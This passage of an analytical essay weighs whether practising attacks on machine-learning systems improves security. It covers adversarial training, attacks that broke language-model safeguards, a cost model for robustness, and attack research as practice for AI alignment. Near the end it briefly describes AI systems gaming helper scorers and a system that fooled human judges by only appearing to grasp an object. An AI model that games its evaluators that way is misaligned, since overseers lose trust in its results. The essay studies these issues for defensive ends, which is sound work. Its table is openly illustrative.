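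The difference lies in what the training minimises. Let L be the model's error, θ its parameters, and δᵢ a recorded attack on the input xᵢ. Training on recorded attacks looks for

min over θ of Σ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ).

The attacks stay the same while the model changes, so the model can learn to resist those particular attacks and nothing else. The stronger method searches for a new worst attack at every step:

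min over θ of Σ [max over δ in A of L(θ, xᵢ + δ)],

where A is the set of changes the attacker may make. Nasr and colleagues say that in image models only this method has produced meaningful robustness, and only against attacks in A. Gmail's adversarial training fell between the two. The team made new attacks throughout training, but aimed them at the public model rather than the one they were training.

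Adversarial training also depends on finding strong attacks to train against. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, a result they attribute to weak attacks during training.

Most of the evidence therefore suggests that practice doesn't produce a robust system. The defence Google adopted is a partial exception, although its designers don't claim that it stops attacks from unrelated models. A fix that fails against experts can still be worth having. The attacks in the 2025 paper broke all four filters they were tried on, but the paper still describes filters as useful against unsophisticated attackers.

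### A trained team

Attackers' skills seem to carry over from one system to another better than fixes do. Carlini worked on the 2020 study, the Gmail study and the 2025 study, and Nasr and Tramèr each worked on two of the three. Together they beat image defences, a file-type classifier and language-model safeguards. This doesn't prove that practice made them skilled, since people with a talent for attacking are also more likely to continue.

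FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, gives a smaller example in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Its researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. A Go player on the team then adapted the winning strategy and, after a few games of trial and error, could often beat another Go program, Leela Zero.

The wider research community retained its lessons less well. Tramèr and colleagues described their reasoning and first ideas as well as their final attacks, so that designers could learn to attack their own defences. Yet in 2025, many designers of language-model defences were testing them on fixed lists of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* calls the state of adaptive testing strictly worse than it was for image models a decade earlier. Carlini and Tramèr contributed to both papers, so they aren't neutral judges,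 but the success rates in the table support the criticism. Raff and colleagues describe the attack on Cylance as a rediscovery of the good-word attack that Lowd and Meek published in 2005.

None of this measures how well a defending team performs. Someone who has learned to break a filter may still be slow to notice an attack in the logs or to decide which accounts to suspend. Contests mainly train the contestants, most of whom don't work for the company whose system they attack. The 2025 contest and the 2021 phishing contest measured what the attackers achieved, not whether the defenders did any better afterwards.

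A provider could measure whether practising attacks prepares its team by leaving some attacks out of the practice. Suppose outside testers prepare ten kinds of attack on a photo filter, practise six with the provider's team and keep four secret. The results below are made up.

| Attacks | Stopped before practice | Stopped after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Six practised kinds | 30% | 90% |
| Four secret kinds | 30% | 40% |

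The 60-point gain on the practised attacks comes largely from patched flaws. The 10-point gain on the secret attacks is the best estimate of how much practice helps against attacks the defenders have not practised, although other changes to the system might explain some of it. Running the secret attacks twice, once with staff on duty and once with only the automatic defences, would show whether the people or the system had improved.

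### Help for attackers

If attackers' skills carry over better than fixes do, practising attacks openly could eventually help attackers more than defenders. The three research teams dealt with this risk differently. Tramèr and colleagues released the code for every attack, which was fairly safe because their targets were research defences. The Gmail team withheld its attack code. The 2025 team published its methods and argued that silence would be more dangerous because companies would keep trusting defences that only appeared to work.

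The argument for publishing is strongest when readers can protect themselves without waiting for a fix, for example by not buying a defence that fails, and weaker when only one provider can act. But the fifth premise is mostly about publication. A provider can practise attacks, patch what it finds and train its staff without telling outsiders, so the risk of helping attackers is seldom a good reason not to practise.

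### The comparison with codebreaking

Cryptography is the most hopeful precedent for attack research. In his May 2020 essay *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, the security writer Bruce Schneier said machine-learning security reminded him of codebreaking in the 1990s, because attacks were easy to find and new defences were broken soon after publication. In cryptography, breaking ciphers taught people how to design better ones, and the field eventually became more stable. According to a 2023 account by FAR.AI, the Data Encryption Standard appeared in 1975 and codebreakers defeated it in 1999, largely because its key was too short. FAR.AI reported that experts still believed its successor, AES, which dates from 2001, to be secure in practice.

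Schneier's main warning, however, was that attackers seldom break ciphers, because the software and computers around them are easier targets. He expected the same of machine learning. Researchers had made a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a gun, but someone who hacked into the system could get the same result by swapping the labels "turtle" and "gun". A company that practises attacking only its classifier may therefore be preparing for the less likely attack.

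Schneier still thought that the model was worth protecting. Strong encryption prevents spies from reading messages in bulk, so they have to break into computers one at a time and choose their targets carefully. Fooling a classifier is safer than breaking into a computer, because the attacker uses the system as any customer would. It may also be easier on a large scale.

He accepted that the comparison is limited, because machine learning has no mathematical foundations comparable to cryptography's. A good cipher also turns similar inputs into unrelated outputs, whereas a classifier must usually give similar inputs, such as two slightly different photographs of a cat, the same label. This is why Gmail's defence uses only one round of AES. A cipher's designer can make an attacker's search longer by lengthening the key, usually with little effect on honest users, but no equivalent is known for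 classifiers.

Schneier predicted that machine-learning security would improve as the science did, until the surrounding software was again the weakest part. The 2025 results suggest this hadn't happened after five years. That is weak evidence against his prediction, because five years is short by the standards of cryptography, where the Data Encryption Standard alone lasted 24 years.

### Whether most companies need a robust model

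Raff and colleagues ask whether robustness is worth its price. In their cost model, an ordinary classifier has accuracy A, and a robust one has accuracy A − z. A share p of all inputs are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary classifier, while the robust one errs on attacks no more often than on anything else. If a successful attack costs r times as much as an ordinary mistake, the two classifiers are equally good when

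z = rpA / (1 + p(r − 1)).

With A = 95% and p = 1%, the robust classifier can afford to lose this much accuracy:

| Cost of an attack compared with an ordinary mistake | Largest worthwhile loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.95 points |
| 10 times | 8.7 points |
| 100 times | 47.7 points |

The first row is the paper's own example, in which the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. Robust models often lose more accuracy than that allows. In the Gmail study, training against ten-byte attacks lowered accuracy from 99% to 97%. If a missed attack cost the same as an ordinary mistake, this would be worthwhile only when at least 2% of all files were attacks. If it cost 100 times as much, one attack in about 4,900 files would be enough. The conclusion depends mostly on r, and Raff and colleagues accept that r can be very large, for example when a fraudster moves a loan out of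 the lender's reach.

The formula also contradicts their claim that a robust model helps most when the ordinary one is least accurate. In the formula, the loss of accuracy worth accepting for robustness rises with A, because a more accurate classifier has more correct answers for an attacker to spoil.

They recommend cheaper protections first. A provider can require a payment card before it answers queries, add hand-written rules, or retrain the model often enough that attacks prepared in advance stop working. It can also have reviewers check a random sample of decisions to estimate what share of inputs are attacks. If the reviewers check 3,000 inputs and find no attacks, the share is probably below 0.1%, provided that they would recognise an attack.

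Raff and colleagues then reviewed eight cases, most of them from a public list of real-world attacks. They found robust models most useful where somebody had already stolen data or where attackers could take the product apart. In another case, researchers built a copy of Proofpoint's spam filter and used it to get past the original. Raff and colleagues thought this needed no remedy, because the rest of the company's detection system was still working. The largest loss was at a government tax office in China, where fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a facial recognition check and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues suggested fingerprints or in-person registration to prevent such fraud.

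The Gmail study is a good reply to part of this argument. Raff and colleagues say that malware authors don't need adversarial examples because ordinary tools for disguising a file are easier to use. Nasr and colleagues describe the opposite situation, in which disguising malware from a specialised scanner is laborious and misrouting the file is easier. Other layers of defence are less reassuring when they depend on the layer that fails. The fix was also cheap, so companies have options besides an expensive robust model or no protection.

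The value of p is not fixed either, since attackers look for the easiest route. Raff and colleagues expect attacks on models to become the easiest route eventually if companies improve everything else. They recommend robustness as a long-term goal, and as an early priority for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others.

Their argument against buying robust models by default is reasonable, but it doesn't count against practising attacks. To use the cost model, a company needs some idea of how easily an attack would succeed and what it would cost, and attack tests are one way to find out. They also recommend that companies at high risk catalogue the plausible attacks on their models.

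### Practice for aligning more capable AI

Some AI safety researchers see attacks on present classifiers as practice for alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Fort makes this argument in *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment* (2024). The two problems are similar in that people can recognise a cat or good behaviour but can't write down an exact rule for either. They train a model on examples instead, and it may match their judgement on ordinary inputs but fail on inputs that an attacker searches for.

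Fort reports that a biologically inspired image classifier matched or beat the most robust earlier models while using 100 to 1,000 times less computing. But these are Fort's own results, and inventors' own results were wrong in all 13 cases that Tramèr and colleagues examined.

FAR.AI argues more specifically that many plans for alignment rely on helper models, such as one that scores the main system's answers during training. Training pushes the main system towards answers that score well, including those that do so only because of errors in the helper's scoring. The helper is then like a filter under attack, with a training process as the attacker instead of a person. FAR.AI notes that such helpers already give high scores to some gibberish.

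The Go experiments suggest that AI helpers don't necessarily become robust as they become more capable. FAR.AI's attacking program took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any human. The researchers had chosen Go because they expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit. In 2023 they guessed that there was a 20% chance of solving robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance of solving it afterwards, and a 35% chance of never solving it. This is why FAR.AI is most interested in alignment methods that still work when the helpers are vulnerable. Practising attacks could help people design such methods by showing which helpers they shouldn't rely on.

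The comparison is weak in several places. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* calls image classification a poor proxy for transformative AI, and small changes to pixels a limited kind of threat. People can also confirm that an altered photograph still shows a cat, but they may not be able to check the work of a system more capable than they are. FAR.AI mentions a training process in which a system learned to appear to grasp an object without doing so, which fooled the human judges. Practice on photographs of cats gives researchers little experience of that problem, or of a system that knows about the tests and tries to pass them dishonestly.

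In a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini called the history of adversarial machine learning a cautionary tale about what their own field might look like in ten years. Adversarial machine learning has few reliable defences to pass on, but alignment researchers could now adopt its tested habit of having somebody else try to break a defence before anyone depends on it.
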